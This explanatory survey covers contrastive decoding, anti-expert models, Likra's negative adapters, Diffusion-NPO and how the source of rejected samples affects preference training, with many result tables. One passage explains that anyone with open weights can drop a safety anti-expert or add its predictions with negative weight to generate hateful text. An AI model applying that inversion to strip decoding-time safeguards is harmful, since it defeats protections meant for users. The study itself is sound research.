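The amateur in contrastive decoding is a weaker model, such as one with 125 million parameters next to one with 13 billion, and is more prone to repetition and generic phrases. It isn't trained specifically on bad text. An anti-expert, by contrast, is trained to have one particular fault and may otherwise be fluent. Later methods such as Likra and Diffusion-NPO train their anti-experts on dispreferred samples.

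The main model can also produce the undesirable predictions itself when given a prompt that brings out bad behaviour. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists ROSE, which contrasts a model's predictions under opposite safety prompts. This needs no training, but the predictions from the second prompt have to be bad enough to be worth subtracting.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared several choices of the model to subtract on grade-school mathematics. The main model was Meta's LLaMA-65B (2023). They used the logits $(1+\beta)z-\beta z^-$ with $\beta=0.5$, which is the DExperts rule with the main model also serving as the expert.

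| Second model | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, fully trained | 49.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
| LLaMA-65B, prompted with wrong solutions | 52.0% |

The fully trained 7B model was too capable to serve as the undesirable model. It presumably shared many of the main model's correct predictions, so subtracting its predictions penalised those too. The bad prompt had little effect because LLaMA-65B still solved 41.3% of the problems when its worked examples were wrong. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that a prompt that impaired the model more might work better.

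Subtracting even a well-chosen amateur model's predictions removes some useful knowledge. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 72.2% to 69.9%, perhaps because small models also predict many common facts correctly.

### Detoxification with DExperts

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, away from toxic text. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and an expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. Using a weight of 2, they then generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts.

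The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, according to Perspective, an automatic classifier. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model measures fluency.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on the least toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
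| GeDi, an earlier steering method | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Learning only from good text helped much less than subtracting a model of bad text (the anti-expert). The anti-expert alone achieved 84% of the full method's reduction in toxicity, but it doubled the perplexity and made the continuations less varied. Adding the expert restored most of the fluency. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to a less effective contrast, because without an expert from the same domain, the system also moves away from everything else that distinguishes online comments from GPT-2's usual text.

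Human raters found a smaller difference, judging the DExperts continuation less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. The difference was smaller partly because they compared single continuations, most of which are harmless with or without steering. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated DExperts with the smaller GPT-2 Small and found that only 4.2% of ordinary continuations were toxic, which DExperts reduced to zero.

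The anti-expert needs little data. With about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning per model, the system avoided toxicity about as well as GeDi. The researchers also used it to steer GPT-3 Ada, whose weights they could not access. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Avoidance alone was much less effective for sentiment. The next table shows the share of positive continuations when Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive text. "Negative prompts" are those that GPT-2 always continued negatively without steering.

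| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Negative anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Positive expert by itself | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| Expert and anti-expert | 94.5% | 36.4% |

The comparison is not exact, because the weight was 2 for the anti-expert alone and 3.2 for the pair, but the gap is very large. This is probably because most alternatives to a toxic sentence are acceptable, while a less negative sentence may still be far from positive. An anti-expert is enough when the base model's other options are already good. The same condition applied to training on rejected samples alone, where Alpaca's ordinary answers were a poor anchor.

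### What contrastive decoding is used for

By 2026, researchers had applied contrastive decoding beyond story writing and arithmetic, usually by running one model on a good and a damaged version of the same input. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) uses it to keep answers faithful to a supplied text and reports an average gain of 6.5 points over greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Results with audio vary widely between models. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the best method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%. On another benchmark, the same method lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average from 75.0% to 73.9%.

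The most popular use with images now looks doubtful. Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are not there. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model again on a noisy copy of the image, on the theory that these predictions come mostly from habit, and subtracts them. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the parts of the method separately. These are the percentages of captions that mention a missing object:

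| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Threshold and subtraction | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The threshold helps because it removes unlikely tokens, making sampling more like greedy decoding. The subtraction made results worse, and replacing it with random noise of a similar size lowered LLaVA's figure from 57.2% to 51.4%. Bendre and colleagues found that the model could still largely identify the objects in the noisy image, so the subtraction cancelled out this information. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already found that the threshold alone improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects by about 2.5%.

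This criticism does not apply to the arithmetic results. O'Brien and Lewis compared their method with greedy decoding, and the threshold cannot change greedy decoding because the most likely token always passes it. The criticism also does not explain the DExperts results, since Liu and colleagues restricted sampling to the top 90% of the probability for their baselines too. The image experiments do show that a second model has to differ from the main one in the fault the developer wants to remove.

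### Running costs

Running a second model during generation adds computation at every token, while a penalty applied during training adds none once training is over. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that a 1.5B amateur adds only 3.25% to the arithmetic operations of a 65B model. An anti-expert as large as the main model doubles the operations, and adding an expert of the same size would triple them.

Using a smaller model does not reduce generation time in proportion to its size. In Liu and colleagues' tests, generating a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 seconds with a small expert and anti-expert added, and 0.33 seconds with large ones. Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2 seconds. Their software was probably inefficient, because running three models of equal size should not take ten times the work.

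The system also needs more memory because it has to hold all the models at once. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) lists alternatives that use a single model, such as contrasting its later layers with its earlier ones. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) saves time instead, by applying the contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain.

A more general remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Earlier methods that combined this with contrastive decoding used the amateur model to write the drafts. The amateur is an awkward choice because it is slow for a drafter and the contrast penalises the tokens the amateur favours.

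*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) drafts tokens with a much lighter component that imitates the main model, and uses the amateur only when checking them. If the drafter gave a token probability $q$ and contrastive decoding gives it $p$, the system accepts the token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The output then has exactly the same distribution as ordinary contrastive decoding.

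On MMLU questions, an 8B Llama model took 7.0 milliseconds per step and its 1B amateur took 3.8, so ordinary contrastive decoding needed 10.8 milliseconds per token. The light drafter took about 3.2 milliseconds to draft five tokens, and checking them took 12.4. Each round produced 2.44 tokens on average, so each token took 6.4 milliseconds. The measured speedup was 1.5 times, somewhat less than these figures imply. Averaged over four tasks, the speedup was between 1.65 and 1.95 times for 8B models and about 2 times for a 70B model.

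Speculative decoding also speeds up models that use no contrast, so running the second model still adds time. With the same drafter, the Llama model alone ran 2.55 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding on grade-school mathematics, while the decoupled version ran 1.75 times as fast. The amateur model therefore added about 46% to the time per token on grade-school mathematics, and it added about 30% on MMLU.

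### Changing the strength after training

An operator can change the weight given to an anti-expert between requests, whereas DPO, KTO and the other training methods fix the strength of a penalty before training starts, and changing it means training again. Liu, Sap and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and fluency as they varied the weight, and suggest letting practitioners or users choose it. An operator could also use a different anti-expert for each community's idea of harmful language, or several at once.

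The contrast strength, $\beta$, needs to be chosen carefully. When O'Brien and Lewis raised it from 0.5 to 1, LLaMA-65B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 56.8% to 44.6%, below the 51.0% it reached without contrast.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, found a much sharper drop in quality when they subtracted the predictions of an "uncensored" Qwen2.5-7B from those of the ordinary version. They gave the uncensored model a prompt that encouraged harmful answers. Raising the weight of the subtraction from 0 to 1 reduced harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

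Their formula explains at least part of this. It subtracts the second model's logits without adding the extra copy of the main model's logits that O'Brien and Lewis use, and it has no plausibility threshold. At a weight of 1, a token's score depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. If the two models agreed completely, every token in the vocabulary would become equally likely.

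Applying the subtraction only where needed worked far better. In CARE, a guard model checks the text as the main model writes it, while the system holds back the last 40 tokens from the user. If the guard finds a problem, the system deletes those tokens and rewrites them with the subtraction, up to five times. At the same weight of 1, this reduced harmful responses to 4.57% and kept the quality score at 49.6. Some of the improvement may come from the repeated attempts. Having the model write a short self-criticism before trying again, without subtraction, gave 4.53% harmful responses and a quality score of 56.0.

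Anyone who has the main model's weights can run it without the anti-expert and get its original behaviour back, with no retraining. They can also add the anti-expert's predictions instead of subtracting them. In the three-token example, a weight of −1 does this and raises token A, which the anti-expert rates most likely, from 50% to about 91%. Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could generate hateful text. The anti-expert is itself a hazard, since it produces the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. These problems matter most for models with downloadable weights. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users cannot switch off the anti-expert unless the company lets them.

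A developer can make the effect of a contrast permanent by training a model on text generated with it. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) had chat models answer about 250,000 instructions while subtracting the predictions of each model's earlier version, before chat training. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers. With Gemma 3 27B as the writer and Llama-3.1-8B as the student, the student scored 54.1 on WildBench, compared with 48.3 after training on Gemma's ordinary answers. Training on the contrastive answers gave a higher WildBench score in all nine pairs of writer and student, though results on the smaller MT-Bench were mixed. The student needs no second model when it runs, but the strength of the contrast is fixed in its weights.

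## Models trained on dispreferred samples

Most of the anti-experts described so far were trained on text with one known fault, such as toxic comments. Preference data contains a broader range of bad examples, since every pair includes a response that someone rejected for whatever reason. A developer can train a second model to imitate these rejected responses, then steer the main model away from the second model's predictions. Imitation uses the ordinary likelihood loss, so it avoids the collapse seen under gradient ascent.

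It is less obvious whether the second model learns what makes an answer wrong or only what the wrong answers in one dataset look like.

### Likra's two adapters

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. Their method, Likra (from "likelihood ratio"), adds two adapters to one language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. One adapter learns from questions paired with right answers, and the other from questions paired with wrong answers. Likra then scores each candidate answer $a$ to a new question $q$ by the difference in log-likelihood:

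$$\log p^+(a\mid q)-\log p^-(a\mid q)$$

The main benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. One question asks which of four substances is a compound, and the right answer is table salt. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Positive adapter | Negative adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table salt | −5.2 | −6.4 | +1.2 |
| Salt water | −4.9 | −4.6 | −0.3 |
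| Sodium | −6.0 | −5.8 | −0.2 |
| Chlorine | −6.3 | −6.0 | −0.3 |

The positive adapter alone would choose salt water, but the negative adapter finds salt water even more likely, so the difference favours table salt. Bayes' rule explains why this is a sensible score:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid q,a)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid q,a)}=\frac{p^+(a\mid q)}{p^-(a\mid q)}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

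With four options, the last factor is 1/3 for every candidate, so if both adapters estimate their probabilities well, the candidate with the largest difference is most likely to be right. A model trained only on right answers gives just the numerator, which is also high for phrases that are common in wrong answers.

The training set had 6,615 questions, each with the right answer and one wrong option picked at random. Hamdan and Yuret also used HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

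| Model and benchmark | No further training | Right answers only | Both adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

With the negative adapter, Mistral answered about 175 more of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions correctly, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

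### The effect of a few wrong answers

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong examples, when only eight more updates raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right examples added less than one point on average.

Likra worked almost as well when trained only on wrong answers, with the unchanged original model in place of the positive adapter. Accuracy jumped at about the same point and ended far above that of the model fine-tuned on right answers. The original model is an unusually simple anchor for negative-only training.

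To see where the probability moved, Hamdan and Yuret measured the likelihood of several kinds of text after test questions.

| Text after a test question | Positive adapter | Negative adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | More likely | Less likely |
| Most likely wrong answer | Slightly less likely | Much more likely |
| Irrelevant text from ARC | Less likely | Somewhat more likely |
| Text from an unrelated benchmark | Less likely | Less likely |

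Training on right answers left tempting wrong answers nearly as likely as before. The negative adapter made correct answers less likely, even though its training data contained none of these questions and no answers labelled as correct. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, and that the negative examples instead let the model use knowledge it already had to answer the questions.

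### Subject knowledge or the style of distractors

Habits in how people write wrong answers could explain the sudden jump equally well. Exam writers design the wrong options, known as distractors, to be tempting, and may do so in ways that a model can detect, such as repeating a word from the question. A hundred examples could be enough for the negative adapter to learn these habits and recognise distractors without using any science. The problem is worse for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so an adapter trained on the wrong endings may partly be detecting machine-written text.

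One of Hamdan and Yuret's experiments tests this in part. They trained the negative adapter on three kinds of wrong answer to the same science questions:

| Source of the wrong answer | Example for the question about compounds | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another option for the same question | "salt water" | 81% |
| A wrong option for a different science question | "reduce the energy requirements" | In between |
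| An unrelated benchmark | "is playing the piano" | About 70% |

The unrelated text contains no science distractors, so their style can't explain why accuracy rose from 66% to 70%. Accuracy may have risen because this adapter learned to ignore the question. Its predictions would then reflect how common a phrase is in general, and subtracting them would correct for candidates that are likely after any question.

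Distractors from other science questions helped less than those from the same question, although they share the same general style. That style therefore can't explain the whole gain either, and the relation between question and answer must matter. Mistral stayed about 8 points ahead of the smaller Llama model with both adapters, the same lead as before training, which suggests that accuracy still depended on each model's knowledge.

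These controls don't rule out cues that depend on the question, such as copied words. One useful test would be to hide the question and check how often the adapters still pick the right option. Another would be to train them on one exam and test them on an exam by different writers. Hamdan and Yuret report neither test, so the style of distractors may account for a substantial part of the 15-point gain.

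The experiment also does not show whether separate learning beats joint learning. The fine-tuned baseline was trained without wrong answers, whereas DPO could have used the same right and wrong answers as pairs. Hamdan and Yuret chose two adapters so they could vary the numbers of right and wrong examples independently. Their results show that wrong answers contain useful information, but DPO might have used it equally well.

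Likra can only rank options it is given. Accuracy was highest when the negative adapter had a weight of 0.9 to 1, and at a weight of 1 the score depends only on the ratio of the two adapters' probabilities. This works for choosing among four sensible options, but in free generation, a token that is extremely rare under both adapters could have the highest ratio. Contrastive decoding solves this problem with a plausibility threshold. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using Likra to check answers or detect made-up facts.

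### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators are a natural place to use a model of rejected samples, because they usually subtract one prediction from another already. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x$, given a prompt $c$. Classifier-free guidance gets two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

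$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x,c)-w\,\epsilon(x,\varnothing)$$

Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.6 for one pixel with the prompt and 0.5 without it. With a guidance strength $w$ of 5, the result is $6\times0.6-5\times0.5=1.1$. This moves the image towards whatever is specific to the prompt. O'Brien and Lewis used the same formula for text, subtracting the predictions of a weaker model. In image generation, the subtracted prediction normally comes from the same network, given either an empty prompt or a negative prompt that lists unwanted features.

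Preference training changes the network on both sides of this subtraction. Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, argue that only the positive side should learn to produce what people like, and that the negative side should learn to produce what they dislike. They therefore train a second model on reversed preferences and use it for the negative prediction. With DPO, this only requires swapping the chosen and rejected images in each pair. With a reward model that scores images from 0 to 1, the second model trains on one minus the score. Diffusion-NPO is unrelated to NPO, the unlearning loss for language models.

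### Keeping the two models similar

A model trained on reversed preferences can differ too much from the main one. If the two noise predictions each have a variance of 1 and are completely independent, the variance of the guided prediction is

$$(1+w)^2+w^2=2w^2+2w+1$$

At $w=5$ this is 61, so the prediction is nearly eight times as large as the noise it should match. If the two predictions have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

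$$1+2w(1+w)(1-\rho)$$

With the same $w$, this value is 7 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99. The two models' outputs need to match on almost everything except what people dislike.

Diffusion-NPO achieves this by mixing weights. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\eta$ the change from ordinary preference training and $\delta$ the change from reversed training. The main model uses $\theta+\eta$, and the negative model uses

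$$\theta_{\text{neg}}=\theta+\alpha\eta+\beta\delta,\qquad \alpha,\beta\in[0,1]$$

When $\alpha=0$, both $\eta$ and $\delta$ contribute to the difference between the two models. They differ only by $\beta\delta$ when $\alpha=1$, because the negative model then shares everything that the main model learned from preference training.

Wang and colleagues found some benefit even without reversed training. They took a model trained with Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for images, and blended 60% of its weights with 40% of the original ones. Automatic judges preferred the trained model's images when this blend supplied the negative prediction. Most scores got worse when the original weights alone supplied it, probably because the positive and negative predictions were too far apart.

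### How much Diffusion-NPO improves images

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small model from 2022. Adding the negative model to Diffusion-DPO raised HPSv2 from 25.05 to 27.60 and ImageReward from 0.11 to 0.31. Both are automatic scores that predict which images people will prefer.

Most of that difference seems to come from the baseline. Its scores match, to the last digit, those in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), which gave the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 an HPSv2 score of only 23.79. Wang and colleagues measured 26.84 for the same model, so the two evaluations are not comparable. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) puts Diffusion-DPO at about 27.3. An appendix to *Diffusion-NPO* has a fairer comparison:

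| Negative side for Diffusion-DPO | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 27.19 | 0.27 |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.96 | 0.13 |
| Model trained on reversed preferences | 27.60 | 0.31 |

By this comparison, the gain is 0.41 instead of 2.55 in HPSv2, and 0.04 instead of 0.20 in ImageReward. These smaller gains were still fairly consistent. For the same prompt, the image made with the negative model scored higher on HPSv2 77% of the time and higher on ImageReward 59% of the time.

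Training the main model for longer might have achieved the same thing. Wang and colleagues tested this by running DPO for up to ten times the usual 2,000 steps:

| DPO steps | HPSv2, alone | HPSv2, with negative model | ImageReward, alone | ImageReward, with negative model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 27.17 | 27.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 14,000 | 27.37 | 27.65 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 20,000 | 27.10 | 27.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

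They emphasise that 20,000 steps of DPO alone scored lower on HPSv2 than 2,000 steps with the negative model, but DPO had passed its peak by then. At 14,000 steps, DPO alone had a higher ImageReward score than the short run with the negative model, though its HPSv2 score never reached that of the short run. The negative model improved both average scores at every length they tried, so it contributed something that longer DPO training did not.

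The exact content of the rejected images had little effect on the HPSv2 score. Blurring or otherwise slightly corrupting them before training gave a score of 27.63, compared with 27.60 for the unaltered images. Shuffling the prompts so that they no longer matched the images lowered the score to 27.52.

### Useful content in rejected images

An image that loses a comparison can still be good, so steering away from everything in it may be wasteful. *CHATS* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones. It can't use the ordinary DPO loss, because that would reward the second model for making rejected images less likely, and nothing would keep that model usable. Its loss instead rewards each model for fitting the images it is trained on better than the reference model does.

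During generation, they combine three predictions. With their default settings, the guided noise is

$$6\,\epsilon^+(x,c)+2.5\,\epsilon^-(x,c)-7.5\,\epsilon^-(x,\varnothing)$$

where $\epsilon^+$ comes from the model of preferred images and $\epsilon^-$ from the model of rejected ones. The second model's prediction with the prompt gets a positive weight, so the rejected images also contribute to the result. Only its prediction without the prompt counts against the image.

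The table gives HPSv2 scores for an in-house image model on photo prompts.

| Training and generation | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- |
| One model, all images | 28.64 |
| One model, preferred images only | 28.70 |
| Two models, ordinary guidance | 29.15 |
| Two models, positive weight on the prompted rejected model | 29.30 |

Leaving out the rejected images barely helped a single model, while training a separate model on them added 0.45 points. The positive weight added another 0.15. This weight may suit this dataset particularly well because the competing images came from two closely matched, high-quality generators, so the losing image was often nearly as good as the winner. The same weighting could be harmful if the rejected images were unsafe.

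Fu and colleagues trained on only 7,459 pairs. Diffusion-DPO did better with a much larger and noisier dataset. They attribute this to Diffusion-DPO's reliance on the difference between the two images in a pair, which is small when both are good.

### Negative models without preference labels

If blurred images work as well as real rejected ones, a developer may not need human labels. *Self-NPO* (2025) trains the negative model on deliberately poor images generated by the original model. It sets the guidance strength to −5, which turns the formula into $-4\,\epsilon(x,c)+5\,\epsilon(x,\varnothing)$ and steers the image away from its prompt. To save time, it runs at most 5 of the usual 25 denoising steps and trains on the model's estimate of the finished image.

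This took about 2 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 384 for full DPO training on reversed pairs. The training has to stop early because the two predictions otherwise drift too far apart.

The next table compares the negative models when a DPO-trained model supplies the positive side. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a larger image model.

| Negative side | ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL | HPSv2.1, SDXL |
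| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.86 | 29.76 |
| Self-NPO, no labels | 0.41 | 0.88 | 29.83 |
| Diffusion-NPO, human labels | 0.31 | 0.92 | 30.48 |

On the smaller model, Self-NPO also raised the HPSv2 score from 25.93 to 27.78. Baselines are a problem here too, since *Self-NPO* reports the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's score as 26.84 in one table and 25.01 in another. The SDXL results are easier to interpret. Human labels did clearly better than Self-NPO, which hardly improved on using the same model for both sides. The paper acknowledges that the method may have a lower ceiling than training on labelled preferences.

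A model of generally bad images can therefore give some of the benefit of a model of rejected images, and perhaps all of it for a weak generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes many obvious mistakes, such as blur and distorted structure, and a deliberately damaged copy of it makes them too. A better generator makes fewer of these mistakes, so improving it may depend more on information about what people dislike.

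### Reusing existing flawed models

In many cases, someone has already trained a model with the unwanted trait. Hobbyists publish thousands of image models tuned to a particular style, for example. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, use such models as anti-experts without any further training. Their method applies the DExperts rule to noise predictions, with any number of expert and anti-expert pairs:

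$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{main}}+\sum_i\gamma_i\,\big(\epsilon_i^+-\epsilon_i^-\big)$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ sets the strength of each pair of expert and anti-expert, and the main model, the expert and the anti-expert can all be different models. In Diffusion-NPO, by contrast, the negative model replaces one side of classifier-free guidance.

Lu and colleagues tried to remove the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, from SDXL's images, even when the prompt asked for it. They used a public model tuned to that style as the anti-expert. They compared the anti-expert with a negative prompt at a strength that removed the same amount of style. They separately scored whether each image looked more like a photograph (positive) or an illustration (negative).

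| Method | Ghibli style removed | Photograph score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 0 | −1.78 |
| Negative prompt | 0.090 | +1.92 |
| Anti-expert | 0.090 | −2.10 |

The negative prompt turned Ghibli-style illustrations into photographs, while the anti-expert removed the style but left them as illustrations. With van Gogh's style, the two methods gave similar results, and the anti-expert needed a weight of 3.1 instead of 0.7. The test used only 24 prompts for Ghibli and 20 for van Gogh.

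Lu and colleagues compared separate and joint learning more directly. They fine-tuned one copy of SDXL on preferred images and another on rejected images, using ordinary training for both, then steered SDXL with the difference between the two copies. PickScore is another automatic score based on human preferences.

| Method | PickScore |
| --- | --- |
| SDXL | 22.11 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 22.34 |
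| SDXL steered by the preferred copy minus SDXL | 22.33 |
| SDXL steered by the preferred copy minus the rejected copy | 22.43 |
| DPO | 22.41 |

The model of rejected images contributed about a third of the total gain, and the two models together matched DPO. By this measure, learning from the two kinds of image separately was about as effective as learning from their difference. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the same arrangement because, they argue, large-scale DPO fine-tuning often generalises poorly. They report consistent gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

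Lu and colleagues also combined five pairs, covering general preference, safety, realism and other qualities, all with a weight of 1. The combination scored higher than SDXL on all five measures, although the increase in safe images, from 95.8% to 97.4%, is within the margin of error. The combination needed eight network evaluations at each denoising step. All the models must share an internal image format and noise schedule, which in practice limits the choice to relatives of one base model.

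Subtraction is less exact for images than for text. A language model gives the probability of each next token, so dividing one model's probabilities by another's produces exactly the intended distribution for that token. A diffusion model works with noisy versions of images, and adding noise to two distributions before taking their ratio gives a different result from taking the ratio first. The guided predictions therefore don't lead exactly to the intended distribution, even if every model is perfect. Correction methods exist, but Lu and colleagues did not use them.

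## Which rejected samples teach the most

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the same prompts and chosen responses, changing only the rejected ones. Accuracy on programming problems ranged from 52.7% to 58.5%, depending on which model wrote the rejected responses. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 56.3%, so training with rejected responses sometimes gave lower accuracy than training without them.

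How much a model learns from a rejected response seems to depend on how convincing the response is, how likely the model was to write it, and how much of it is wrong. A convincing answer may be one the model was unlikely to write, which partly explains an apparent conflict between recent studies.

### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Many wrong answers contain an obvious blunder, which a model soon learns to avoid. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, wanted rejected answers whose reasoning looks sound. These are hard to collect, because a model that reasons well usually gets the right answer. So they trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B model with reverse GRPO, which is ordinary GRPO with a reward for being wrong:

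$$r=\begin{cases}1+\lambda_r\,r_{\text{rm}}+\lambda_c\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{wrong answer, proper format}\\ \lambda_c\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{correct answer, proper format}\\ -1 & \text{improper format}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is another model's rating of the reasoning. Both range from 0 to 1. The table below uses invented scores and sets both weights to 0.5. Its last column shows the reward after GRPO subtracts the average.

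| Answer | $r_{\text{rm}}$ | $r_{\text{cot}}$ | Reward | Compared with average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.90 | +1.24 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.30 | +0.64 |
| Correct | not used | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.21 |
| No final answer | not used | not used | −1.00 | −1.66 |

Without the format rule, the model could be "wrong" simply by leaving out the final answer.

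Di and colleagues then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Each model's own correct answers were the chosen responses, and the convincing mistakes were the rejected ones. The table gives averages over five mathematics and two science benchmarks. They differ from the paper's averages, which divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
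| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| RL | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then fine-tuning on wrong answers | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO against ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO against convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Convincing mistakes were clearly better than ordinary ones, but mostly because ordinary ones made the models worse. The gain from convincing mistakes over RL alone was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, well short of the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The science results were also erratic, with the 7B model gaining 4.8 points on one benchmark and losing 3.5 on the other.

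A test without the RL stage gives better evidence that plausibility matters. DPO against convincing mistakes raised the 7B model's mathematics average from 33.3 to 34.5. When Di and colleagues removed the reward-model score from reverse GRPO, so that mistakes were no longer rewarded for looking correct to the reward model, the average fell to 32.3.

Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty reasoning, while the convincing ones tended to rely on a false fact or a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument.

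### Wrong answers from smaller models

Cai and colleagues studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct solutions to about 76,000 programming problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 others. In each DPO pair, GPT-4o's solution was the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test was the rejected one.

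The obvious source of rejected programs is the student itself, since those are the mistakes it actually makes. Smaller models turned out to be better sources. These are the results for the 14B student on 5,000 new problems:

| Source of rejected programs | Solved, greedy decoding | Solved, average of four samples | Solved at least once in four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning on chosen) | 62.5% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
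| The student itself | 63.3% | 58.2% | 73.7% |
| Original 14B model | 62.0% | 59.6% | 72.3% |
| 7B model | 64.4% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| 3B model | 64.3% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.5B model | 64.2% | 62.5% | 73.5% |

In the sampled results, every smaller Qwen model was a better source of rejected programs than either the student or its original version, at all four student sizes. Generating the programs with the smaller models also took only 1% to 50% of the computation that the original model of the student's size would have needed.

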